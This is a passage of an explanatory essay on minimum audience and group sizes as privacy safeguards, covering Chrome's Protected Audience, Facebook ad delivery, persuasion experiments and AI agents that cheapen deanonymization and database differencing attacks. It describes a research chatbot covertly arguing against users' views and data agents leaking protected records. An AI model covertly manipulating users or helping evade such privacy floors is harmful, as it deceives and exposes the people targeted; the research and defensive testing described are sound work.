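Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a simplified version of Urania that had no minimum cluster size. With ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the cautious attacker's answers were correct, depending on the model family, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. An ε of 25 offers almost no formal protection, so the noise gave more protection in practice than the formal guarantee. With ε = 50, the answers were always correct for Qwen. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both *CLIOPATRA* and the Urania paper, so he helped develop the alternative that *CLIOPATRA* found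 more promising.

Google's study of image generation suggests that the loss can be much smaller with enough data. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania on 2.1 million conversations and published summaries of about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04. At that level, adding or removing one conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely. They don't report how many topics the noise hid, so the study doesn't show whether Urania's coverage has improved.

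The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone with many conversations. If someone had 20 in Google's sample, their combined ε could reach 0.8, which allows a factor of about 2.2 and is still fairly strong protection. With the ε of 5 in Liu and colleagues' strictest test, the combined limit would be 100, too high to guarantee meaningful protection. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

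A newer method can preserve more detail if researchers know what they want to ask. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of questions, sorts the conversations into categories that would answer them, and produces an artificial table with similar statistics for publication. With ε between 1 and 10, an AI system answered 53 to 72% of factual test questions correctly using SHIP's tables, compared with 3 to 23% using Urania's summaries. The comparison favours SHIP because it was designed for this task, while Urania is meant for exploring data without specific questions in mind. Chen and colleagues didn't test how well SHIP finds uses that nobody thought to ask about, although finding such uses was one of Anthropic's main reasons for building Clio.

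## Large audiences that receive individually written messages

An advertiser with an audience of a million people can show all of them the same ad, divide them among a thousand versions, or have software write a separate version for each person. The audience meets the platform's minimum size in all three cases, but the average number of people who see the same text falls from a million to a thousand, and then to one. A message can become individual after the platform checks the audience size because an algorithm chooses who sees it, software writes many versions of it, or it is part of a conversation.

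### How the platform chooses who sees an ad

A platform rarely shows an ad to every eligible person. It holds an auction among the ads each person could see, and on Facebook the result depends partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on how relevant Facebook expects the ad to be to that person. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) measured how this affects political ads. They spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads, mostly copied from real campaigns, and compared them with neutral ads that encouraged people to vote.

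Facebook reported viewers' locations but not their political leanings. The researchers therefore uploaded a list of registered Democrats from one part of North Carolina and Republicans from another, and inferred each viewer's party from their location. They also ran ads with the two parts swapped.

When ads had identical targeting and budgets, Democrats made up more than 65% of the people who saw Democratic content, 47% of those who saw neutral content, and less than 40% of those who saw Republican content. Among conservative users, an ad for Bernie Sanders reached 4,772 people on its first day and one for Donald Trump reached 7,588. Facebook charged $15.39 per thousand views for the Sanders ad and $10.98 for the Trump ad.

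Viewers' reactions can't fully explain the difference. In another test, the researchers ran three ads that looked the same to users and led to the same voter information page, but each showed Facebook's software a different page: a Sanders page, a Trump page or a neutral one. Facebook still delivered the ads to different people, so it must have at least partly decided who would see each ad before viewers reacted. The skew did not appear when the audience consisted of campaign donors. The researchers could test only their own ads, and the results date from 2019.

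A platform's ad delivery algorithm can match messages to people without the advertiser knowing anything about them. An advertiser can upload ten versions of an ad, each playing on a different fear, and let the platform find the people most likely to respond to each. Ali and colleagues point out that a broader audience may give the platform more influence over who sees what, so a higher minimum audience size could increase this kind of sorting. An attacker can't rely on it to reach a chosen person, because the algorithm selects people by their predicted response rather than their identity.

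### Software that writes the versions

Advertisers once had to write each version of an ad themselves. Google's responsive search ads, introduced in 2018, assemble ads from up to 15 headlines and four descriptions. If each ad shows three headlines and two descriptions, there are 32,760 possible arrangements. Google's AI Max, introduced for search ads in May 2025, can also write new headlines and descriptions based on an advertiser's website and existing ads.

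Meta's Advantage+ creative tools generate alternative texts and images, and Meta chooses which version to show to whom. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to let advertisers automate entire ads by the end of 2026 and vary them by the viewer's location. Someone in a snowy place might see a car driving up a mountain, while someone in a city might see the same car on a street.

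In these examples, ads are adapted to a kind of person or a place, which is far from writing to one individual. But a minimum audience size doesn't prevent an advertiser from writing a different message to each person in the audience.

### Conversations, email and calls

A chatbot writes a new text for every user, so counting people who receive identical messages makes little sense. An operator could instead count the people whose chatbots follow the same hidden instructions. But one set of instructions can require a chatbot to treat different people in opposite ways.

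Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested such a chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It argued for a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) when talking to opponents of the idea, and against it when talking to supporters. More than a thousand people used this version, so a rule requiring at least 1,000 people to share the same instructions would have allowed it, even though two neighbours could have received opposite arguments.

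Email, direct messages and phone calls normally involve no check on audience size. A shop with 40,000 addresses can send 40,000 different emails, and a fraudster can send just one. Mail services limit bulk sending, so a single personal message attracts the least scrutiny. Gmail, for example, has stricter requirements for anyone who sends its users about 5,000 or more messages a day.

### Chrome's minimum for each ad

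Google's Protected Audience system for the Chrome browser did set a minimum audience for the ad itself. PPC Land reports that Microsoft's Edge browser had a comparable rule.

Chrome ran the ad auction on the user's own device. If the winning ad had not yet met the minimum audience size, the browser showed the best ad that had, or none. The win still counted towards the minimum, so an ad could reach it without first being shown to anyone. WICG's design document, *Protected Audience API (formerly known as FLEDGE)*, describes the test as whether at least 50 people would have been shown the ad without this restriction.

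Google's server also added noise to the threshold, so an outsider couldn't easily tell which person's visit had released the ad. With a nominal minimum of 50, Thomson calculated that the actual threshold would usually be between 35 and 58.

#### What counted as the same ad

Chrome recognised an ad mainly by its web address rather than its text. The browser normally fetched the ad's content when it displayed the ad, so an advertiser could get an address approved with a harmless ad and then change the text. Thomson suggested that someone could take over the addresses of a finished campaign, change the text, and use the ads to target individuals.

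Chrome also allowed ads made of several pieces, such as a row of products, and applied the minimum to each piece separately. A shop with 40 approved products could choose five of them in 658,008 ways, so a person could see a combination that nobody else saw. This is another failure of composition, although a row of products is much less flexible than written text.

Even a perfect check would have allowed a lot of tailoring. With a minimum of 50 people per ad, an audience of a million can receive 20,000 different ads.

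#### Fake viewers and hidden signals

An attacker could also inflate the count with accounts it controls. To make this harder, Google accepted contributions only from browsers with a token tied to a Google account, and limited how many tokens each account received. Long and Evans (2024) estimated in *Evaluating Google's Protected Audience Protocol* that an attacker would need u × k / t accounts, where u is the number of people to single out, k is the minimum count and t is the number of tokens per account. With a minimum of 50 and ten tokens per account, singling out 1,000 people would take 5,000 accounts.

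Thomson described how to avoid the fake accounts by buying cheap ad space and letting ordinary visitors supply the wins. Google's designers had encountered a similar weakness. They had considered a minimum for the addresses from which browsers fetched updates to an advertiser's data, but dropped it, partly because adding users to a group cost so little.

The minimum was also supposed to help prevent websites from tracking people, but Long and Evans found a way to bypass this protection too. An advertiser's code could hide part of a user's identification number in the amount it bid, and a cooperating website could hide the rest in the score it gave the bid. Google planned to round both numbers, but together they could still carry 32 bits, enough to distinguish more than a billion people.

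In an analysis of Google's planned reporting system, the researchers simulated 10,000 people visiting a sensitive website, out of a million who had identified themselves on another site. About 21 advertisers working together named 10,000 people as visitors and were right about 9,913 of them. Google planned to protect the reports with differential privacy, using a default ε of 10, but each advertiser had a separate privacy allowance, so the advertisers could combine their reports until the signal exceeded the noise.

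#### Why Google retired it

Google planned to apply the minimum to all Chrome traffic from the third quarter of 2024, when it also expected to stop supporting third-party cookies. Ending that support would have given advertisers a reason to use Protected Audience, but Google kept the cookies, and the minimum never went beyond a limited trial.

According to Jensen, the number of times websites added visitors to interest groups then fell almost a hundredfold, and almost none of the remaining auctions produced a winner. In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) tracked the 10,000 most popular websites for six months and found that use was already declining before Google announced the retirement. Google planned to remove the system in Chrome 150, in July 2026, but its document *Chrome 153* still lists the removal among the changes.

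Advertisers had little reason to accept the restrictions while the older method still worked, so Google's reason for abandoning the minimum was not that it had failed to protect people. The trial was also too short to show how well a minimum per ad would work if advertisers had to use it.

### How much tailoring adds

Requiring a minimum number of people per message would matter more if tailoring made messages much more persuasive. Experiments on tailoring have had conflicting results, partly because they compare different things.

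In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages about four political issues for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the recipient's demographic and political details raised support for the position they argued by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 6.20 points for generic messages. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study found no benefit from tailoring.

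Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). In their experiment, 900 people each debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew details such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human debater. This is equivalent to GPT-4 being more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. Without those details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

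But the 81.2% figure comes from comparing GPT-4, which had personal information, with humans who didn't, so it combines the effect of the information with any advantage GPT-4 has as a debater. Hackenburg and Margetts compared the same model with and without the information. The sample behind the 81.2% figure was also about a tenth the size of theirs, and the confidence interval was wide, from 26% to 161%.

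Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring in conversations on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Giving models personal information increased their effect by only about 0.4 percentage points on average. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions changed persuasiveness by up to 27%.

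This result probably understates how much more persuasive chatbots become by adapting to people. Even a chatbot that knows nothing about someone at the start can respond to their objections, so the "generic" condition already includes some tailoring. In the same study, conversations were about 40 to 50% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. The conversations also contained more information, so the whole difference can't be attributed to adaptation.

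The effect of tailoring may also depend on the topic. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which opinions on a basic income shifted whether or not the message was chosen to suit the recipient, while opinions on an immigration policy clearly shifted only when it was. The kind of information used may matter too. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to physiological signals, notes that messages tailored to personality or values can outperform generic ones, although large studies have found little benefit over strong generic prompts. It also describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how they donated.

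Results from real advertising are hard to interpret because the platform also influences who sees each ad. Matz and colleagues found that Facebook ads matched to people's personalities got more clicks and more of the actions advertisers wanted. According to Ali and colleagues, other researchers objected that Facebook's delivery algorithm could have distorted the comparison by showing the two versions of the ads to different kinds of people. In that case, the difference in clicks might not have come from the wording.

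#### Persuasion in everyday use

Most of these experiments paid people to read a message or discuss a political topic. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose assistant. After four weeks, they assigned some of them to a version that, for eight weeks, covertly argued against the user's view of a basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. A comparison group used the normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

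| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated change in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

After five weeks, only a third of the covert version's users had been in a conversation that mentioned a basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40% of users still never had one. Lack of exposure can't explain the whole gap. If the entire effect came from the 60% who did have one, it would have been about 0.06 standard deviations for them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap is presumably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

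In a separate test, the researchers gave the assistant similar covert instructions to promote social media and paid people to discuss it. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.10 three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work when people spend time on the topic.

The study shows that results from people paid to talk to a chatbot can greatly overstate what it would achieve in ordinary use. It can't isolate the effect of tailoring, because it didn't include a chatbot that gave everyone the same arguments.

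### Deceiving one person

These experiments measured average effects on fairly ordinary attitudes, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose tailored messages persuade one person in 1,000 to do something disastrous and have no effect on anyone else. That would be enough for an attacker who already knows which person is vulnerable, but the average effect would be only 0.1 percentage points. If about half the people in an experiment would give the measured answer anyway, researchers would need almost four million people in each group to detect that effect reliably, far more than even the largest of these experiments had.

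Tailoring also serves a different purpose in fraud than in political messages, where it makes an argument more appealing. A forged invoice uses personal details to make a false claim believable, and the kinds of details used in the political experiments, such as age, education and party, would hardly help with that.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this in *Evaluating large language models' capability to launch fully automated spear phishing campaigns*. Their software researched each recipient on the web and wrote an email based on what it found. In a study of 101 people, 54% of those sent these emails clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for arbitrary phishing emails. The groups were small, and the arbitrary emails may also have been less well written, so tailoring may not account for the whole difference. Clicking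 a link is also a much smaller step than paying a false invoice. But the 42-point gap is much larger than any benefit from tailoring in the political experiments.

A minimum number of people per message would therefore probably do little to limit mass political persuasion, because a good generic text seems to work nearly as well as an individually written one. It could do much more against fraud that depends on facts about one person, but a forged invoice, for example, would normally arrive by email, where no minimum applies.

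## Do AI agents make evasion cheaper?

To get around an aggregation floor, an attacker has to find facts about the target, find a combination of permitted steps that singles the target out, carry out those steps and check the result. If these cost F, S, C and V, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

(F + S + C + V) / p

AI agents are language models that can search the web, run code and operate other software with little supervision. They could reduce any of the four costs or raise p, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

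Suppose an attacker wants to show an ad to one person on a platform with a minimum audience of 100. The platform counts people after filtering, so the attacker needs 99 other accounts that pass the filters. The amounts in this table are invented.

| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | $200 | $4 |
| Finding the steps | $300 | $10 |
| Carrying them out, mostly buying accounts | $150 | $150 |
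| Checking the result | $50 | $5 |
| Total per attempt | $700 | $169 |
| Average cost of a success, if half the attempts work | $1,400 | $338 |

The agent saves the attacker about three-quarters of the cost. If the platform raised its floor to 1,000 and accounts cost ten times as much, the average cost would be $4,100 without the agent and $3,038 with it, a saving of about a quarter. An agent saves the least when most of the money goes to things it can't produce, such as accounts.

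The formula counts the cost of the steps each time, but an attacker can often reuse earlier work. The researchers who padded Facebook lists in 2018 used the same 19 names for many targets. The formula also assumes that an attacker who fails can try again or choose another victim. If the attacker wants one particular person who has never posted anything online, more attempts may not help.

### Finding facts about the target

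Agents have clearly made it cheaper to identify people from what they write under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do this for 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An agent then searched the web for the person described.

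The agent correctly identified 226 people, a recall of 67%, and 90% of its answers were right (its precision). Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

The researchers knew the right answers only because these users had made their identities public, and such people probably also reveal more in their posts. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was 25 to 52% and precision 72 to 90%. The researchers also tested the agent on real anonymized interviews in which scientists told Anthropic how they used AI. It identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen's shorter account for general readers, gives the result as 9 of 125, a total that includes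 the scientists the team didn't try to identify.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used invented interviews about real people so that the correct identities would be known. They collected public information about 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, and had a language model write an interview based on each person's information. The five best configurations identified 47 to 48% of the people, taking an average of 41 to 258 seconds per interview. Two of the five used open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without a provider monitoring them.

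These people had also chosen to put themselves online. The rate for real interviews was much lower. Of the 1,250 interviews Anthropic published, Wen and Li found matches for 43, or 3.4%, that held up after several rounds of checking. At that rate, if each attempt cost the $1 to $4 that Lermen's team paid, each identification would cost about $30 to $120.

Agents don't always outperform older methods. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, ICML, 2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names. The researchers drew samples of 1,000 customers and gave the attacker a few of one customer's ratings, with some stars and dates slightly changed. The attacker had to find that customer's full record.

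| Ratings known to the attacker | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

In the paper's headline comparison, with only two ratings known, GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time and the classical method 56.0%. The classical method allowed dates to differ by up to 14 days. Raising that limit to 21 days, the largest shift the researchers had introduced, increased its accuracy to 60.2%. Claude 4.5 did worse than either version of the classical method, though its results varied widely between samples. With eight known ratings, all the methods were almost always right.

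The classical method costs almost nothing to run once an expert has written and tuned it. The agents needed only a plain-language description of the task, so their main advantage is that they require less expertise. They can also work with material that isn't organized into comparable columns. Ko and colleagues gave another agent 40 old search histories, chosen for their repeated references to the same places, jobs or interests, and it identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources.

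Most of these tests start with an anonymous text and end with a name. Someone trying to evade a floor usually knows the name already and needs the person's traits, such as the interests that make them unique on Facebook. In another experiment, closer to this situation, Lermen and colleagues searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. Language models found 45.1% of these people at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for a classical method. An attacker who finds such an account can use everything the person wrote there as side information. The researchers also cite AutoProfiler, an earlier system that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92% accuracy.

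People who reveal little are still hard to find. When the team linked Reddit accounts using only the films their owners discussed, it correctly matched, at 90% precision, 3.1% of people with one film in common between their accounts and 48.1% of those with ten or more. None of these studies tested whether the interests an agent infers match the ones Facebook has assigned to the person. An attacker would need to know those assigned interests to target an ad by interest.

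An AI agent can save an attacker a lot of work if the attacker has to describe the target and the target has written a lot online. It saves much less if the attacker can upload a list, because the attacker then needs only the target's email address or phone number, which a former partner or colleague probably has.

### Finding steps that work

Software could already discover attacks on databases without using language models. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) describes a program that tries to learn a yes-or-no secret about one person from a database's counts. It starts with 100 random sets of 100 questions each and tries them on practice data. For each set, it trains a simple statistical model to guess the secret from the answers. It then keeps the sets that produce the most accurate guesses, makes small changes to them and tries again, for up to 200 rounds.

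The researchers tested it on their own versions of two real systems that combined a low minimum count with noise. Diffix, a commercial product, withheld counts below a threshold that varied around four. TableBuilder, from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, withheld counts of four or fewer. Random guesses about the secret would be right half the time.

| System | Best attack designed by experts | QuerySnout |
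|---|---|---|
| Diffix | 73–77% | 78–80% |
| TableBuilder | 57–78% | 85% |

At least 97% of the program's accuracy came from differencing. The researchers made differencing easier to discover by having the program copy questions and alter the copies, but they didn't tell it which questions to ask.

The attacker practises on a private copy of the system, so the real one receives only the final 100 questions. A limit on questions therefore restricts the final attack, but the attacker can still search for it freely on the copy. With ten questions, the program still guessed correctly 69% of the time against Diffix. However, the attacker needed a copy of the protection software and a dataset similar to the real one. The targets were also people with a unique combination of five known attributes.

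Differential privacy protected people better when the privacy budget, ε, was small. With a total ε of 1, QuerySnout was right 63 to 64% of the time under the same assumptions, and the best possible attack about 70%. With an ε of 10, QuerySnout was right about 99% of the time.

*QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) made the search 18 times faster and raised the accuracy against Diffix to between 80 and 83%. It also tested fixes that Diffix's developers had added after earlier attacks. On one set of census records, the fixes reduced the accuracy of existing attacks from 80.3% to 72.7%, and a new search that took the fixes into account raised it to 74.7%. That two-point recovery is small compared with the variation between repetitions, which was about five points. The latest version of Diffix blocks the known attacks of this kind by no longer letting users set conditions on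 whom a question covers, which makes it much less useful.

Language models can search more freely because they can propose methods that nobody programmed in. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) used agents for a related task, working out whether a text was in a language model's training data. The agents described an idea in words, wrote the code, tested it and recorded the result for later attempts.

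Within 100 attempts, the AI agents often found better methods than human researchers had. In the clearest case, the score rose from 0.547 to 0.730, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even so, with false alarms limited to 1%, the new method recognised only 8% of the texts that had been in the training data. The study shows that agents can design privacy attacks, but it didn't involve a minimum audience or group size.

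Attackers can evade many floors with known methods. Padding an advertising list and then filtering it has been a public method since 2014, and the tracker formula for databases has been public since 1979. For these attacks, an agent mainly saves an unskilled attacker the work of finding and understanding the method. It could save an expert more time against a system that combines a floor with several other defences, where automated search was already making progress.

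### Carrying out the steps on a database

A data agent plans and runs database queries to answer requests made in ordinary language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested whether these agents would combine permitted answers to reveal protected records. In some tests the attacker asked the questions one by one, and in others the attacker gave the agent one broad goal and left it to choose the queries and combine the results.

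The researchers tested four open-source systems and two commercial ones. They also ran one of the open-source systems, DB-GPT, with four language models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| System | Attacker asks each question | Agent plans from one goal |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
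| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| Range for all four open-source systems with their original models | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| Google BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% |

Each percentage for a single system comes from 25 tests, so 4% means one success. With so few tests, the true rate behind that 4% could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 20%. The difference between 40% with DeepSeek and 4 to 8% with the other three models is unlikely to be due to chance. Those three also did worse when they had to plan the whole attack than when the attacker asked each question, perhaps because stating the full goal makes the intention easier to recognise.

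The researchers counted any unauthorised effect as a success, so an agent didn't have to rebuild a complete record. They note that the attack exploits the absence of minimum group sizes, query limits and differential privacy. The study therefore shows that data agents can do the subtraction themselves, but it doesn't show that they can get around a minimum group size.

A minimum group size alone might not have made much difference, though, because differencing can use totals that each cover many people. A limit on queries or a comparison with earlier answers would be harder to get around, but the study tested neither.

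An agent may also identify a person when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues built small test cases in which an anonymized source and a named source shared a few clues. When they asked Claude 4.5 for an ordinary analysis, it identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A manager could thus learn a colleague's salary from a data agent without trying to.

Attacking a database can take almost no human work, since the agent writes the queries and does the arithmetic. The attacker still needs access to the data, and the system may refuse.

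### Accounts, money and waiting

On an advertising platform, the attacker also needs an advertising account, a way to pay and enough people to meet the minimum audience size. If the platform counts only active people who can see the ad, the attacker has to control the other accounts or find someone who controls them. At the invented price in the first table, the 24,999 accounts needed to pad a list to OpenAI's minimum would cost nearly $38,000. An agent could help run these accounts, but it can't make a platform accept them, and thousands of new accounts behaving alike are easier to notice than one.

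Agents don't make payment rules easier to meet either. Google's spending requirement for targeting customer lists applies whether a person or an agent runs the account. If a platform verifies advertisers' identities, the agent has to use somebody's identity. Delivering the ad also takes time, and an agent can't make the target open the app sooner.

Rate limits, which restrict how much someone can request in a given time, work best against attacks on many people. Lermen recommends rate limits, detection of automated data collection, and restrictions on bulk exports as the most effective short-term measures for online platforms. They would probably do little to stop someone who needs to read only one person's posts.

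Some attacks already cost so little that an agent could hardly make them cheaper. Examples are the 2020 Facebook campaigns that each reached one person, and padding an audience with ordinary users on a platform that doesn't recount it after filtering. The obstacles that agents can't remove hardly hinder these attacks.

Advertisers could automate their campaigns before AI agents existed. Meta, for example, documents an interface through which a developer's software can create a customer audience and check its status. An agent connected to such an interface can use the account's existing functions, but the account is still subject to the minimum audience size and the spending rules. The agent mainly saves labour for an attacker who wants to prepare a separate campaign for each of several hundred people, while a former partner who wants to reach one person saves perhaps an hour.

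### Checking the result

An agent's guess is more useful to an attacker who can tell whether it is right. Wen and Li asked their agents to state their confidence in each name. For the six strongest configurations, 18 to 45% of all names were correct, compared with 89 to 97% of those marked with high or very high confidence. An attacker could discard the less confident guesses without further research.

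This filter doesn't work equally well for every model. Without web search, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" confidence answers fell from 99% to 55%. An attacker would therefore have to test a model on people whose identities they already know before relying on its confidence. Careless attackers may skip this step because a wrong identification mostly harms an unrelated person.

Ad platforms often report how many people a campaign reached, so agents add little there. With database totals, an agent can check its answer by repeating the subtraction with other groups, which takes little effort unless the system limits the number of queries.

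### Automated testing by defenders

Defenders can use the same tools. Creţu and colleagues offered QuerySnout as a way to test a system before releasing it, and the faster QueryCheetah made it practical to test every person in a dataset whose combination of known attributes was unique. The attacks' accuracy varied by tens of percentage points from one person to another, so a test on a small sample could miss the people who are most exposed.

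Defenders can also use records of attacks to learn what to remove. Wen and Li trained a small language model on what their agents had searched for and found, to mark the passages in an interview that revealed people's identities. In 143 interviews that at least one agent had solved, deleting the marked passages, less than 3% of the text, reduced the agents' average success rate from 75% to 35%. Standard software that hides names of people, places and organizations reduced it only to 62%.

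An operator can fix a database or an advertising system for all its users at once, whereas an attacker has to spend time or money on each new target. But the operator can't withdraw what people have already published elsewhere, so testing helps more to defend against the later parts of an attack than against the search for facts.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies ran agents against a live system that enforced a minimum group or audience size and measured the resources each successful evasion took. The re-identification studies and the study of data agents involved no such minimum. The tests of Diffix and TableBuilder did, but they used purpose-built search programs rather than agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, found a similar gap, since no existing benchmark follows an agent through all the kinds of data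 it uses while holding it to a single privacy policy.

In a useful experiment, researchers would recruit volunteers and give a person, a conventional program and an AI agent the same budget to try to reach them, or learn a harmless secret about them, despite a working minimum audience or group size. The researchers would record the money and time spent, the accounts used or blocked, and every wrong person reached. They would repeat the test with different minimum sizes, and with the platform counting people before and after applying filters.

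The budgets should be equal because an attacker with a larger budget may look more capable than it is. *SwarmLeak* (2026) offers a model for this comparison from a different setting, in which attackers tried to get AI agents in workplace group chats to disclose confidential information. A group of attacking agents had no advantage over a single agent when both could use the same amount of text.

For advertising, platforms are in the best position to run this experiment. They can see which accounts are real and who received each ad, while outside researchers risk losing their advertising accounts by running it.

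## How a floor could be written into AI deployment policy

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a minimum audience size for messages its models help write. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid political campaigning whatever the audience size. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Banned uses include "individualized or segmented campaign messages", even if a person reviews them first, and working out which voter should receive which message. Campaigns can still use OpenAI's models to summarize polls, write internal memos or edit a speech that a person will deliver.

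OpenAI's ban on "scaled" political campaigning is stricter than a floor, because a campaign can't use ChatGPT even to write a mass email to a million voters. But OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", so somebody has to judge whether 30 emails are too many. The ban doesn't apply to shops, although OpenAI separately forbids classifying individuals by their behaviour or personal traits.

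Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign content. In August 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive uses and voter targeting, because users had complained that it got in the way of policy research and civic education. The narrower rules still prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, omits that clause. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on such targeting. A campaign can now apparently have Claude write a different message to every voter, as long as the messages are truthful and the campaign doesn't hide where they come from.

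Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Asking Claude to help pad an advertising list would break this rule if the platform's terms prohibit padding. Anthropic therefore indirectly supports other companies' floors, although it has no floor of its own for messages.

European rules don't set a minimum audience either. Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, lets advertisers use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to this use. It also bans profiling based on especially sensitive data, such as religion or health. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. It defines this risk in terms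 of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so a campaign against one private person seems to fall outside it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, comes closest to setting a minimum group size. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous if it passes three tests. No combination of attributes may be unique to one person, no one can link a record to other data about the same person, and no one can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. The first test amounts to k-anonymity with k = 2. The other two depend on what an attacker could find out, which group size alone doesn't determine. In one of the EDPB's examples, differencing reveals an engineer's salary.

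The guidelines are still a draft, and public consultation on them ended on October 30, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Anthropic already uses the three tests to assess the usage data it shares with researchers.

### Facebook's proposed minimum for political ads

Facebook considered a higher minimum audience size for political ads at least twice. The Nation Thailand's *Critics say Facebook's powerful ad tools may imperil democracy* (2019) reports that company officials discussed limiting narrow targeting after the 2016 US election but dropped the idea because it had too little support. They returned to it in 2019, after Facebook's decision to exempt politicians from fact-checking caused an outcry. Accounts of the proposed minimum ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 people, compared with 100 at the time. Engadget's *Facebook may restrict highly targeted political ads* (2019) reports that Facebook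 had asked large Democratic and Republican ad buyers for their views.

Supporters argued that a false claim is easier to spot and challenge when more people see it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, feared that narrow targeting would split the electorate into hundreds of thousands of separate audiences.

Both major parties objected to limits on targeting. The Democratic National Committee told Facebook that severe limits would hurt voter participation, and asked for better enforcement and fact-checking instead. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, had praised Facebook for letting him find 15 people in the Florida Panhandle whom he would never buy a television ad to reach. Tom Bonier, who ran a Democratic voter data firm, told Quartz that a candidate could use narrow targeting to promote gun control to likely supporters without stirring up its opponents.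 Critics disliked that opponents wouldn't see such messages and so couldn't answer them.

Facebook decided in January 2020 not to limit the targeting of political ads. In *Expanded Transparency and More Controls for Political Ads*, Facebook product director Leathern (2020) explained that charities, political groups and campaigns had described the targeting tools as important for reaching key audiences. Leathern added that more than 85% of US presidential candidates' spending on Facebook went to ad campaigns with estimated audiences above 250,000.

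That figure suggests that even a minimum audience of 10,000 would have affected only a small part of presidential campaigns' spending. It doesn't show how many ads had small audiences, because an ad for 500 people costs very little. It also leaves out local candidates, who have fewer voters to reach.

### Drafting a rule

The rule developed here is an illustration, not a proposal from any company or government. The first draft is short:

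> Nobody may use an AI system to send a message tailored to fewer than 1,000 people.

The number is as arbitrary as the platforms' own minimums. The policy's wording matters more, as the earlier example shows if the man tries again to reach the former partner who has blocked him.

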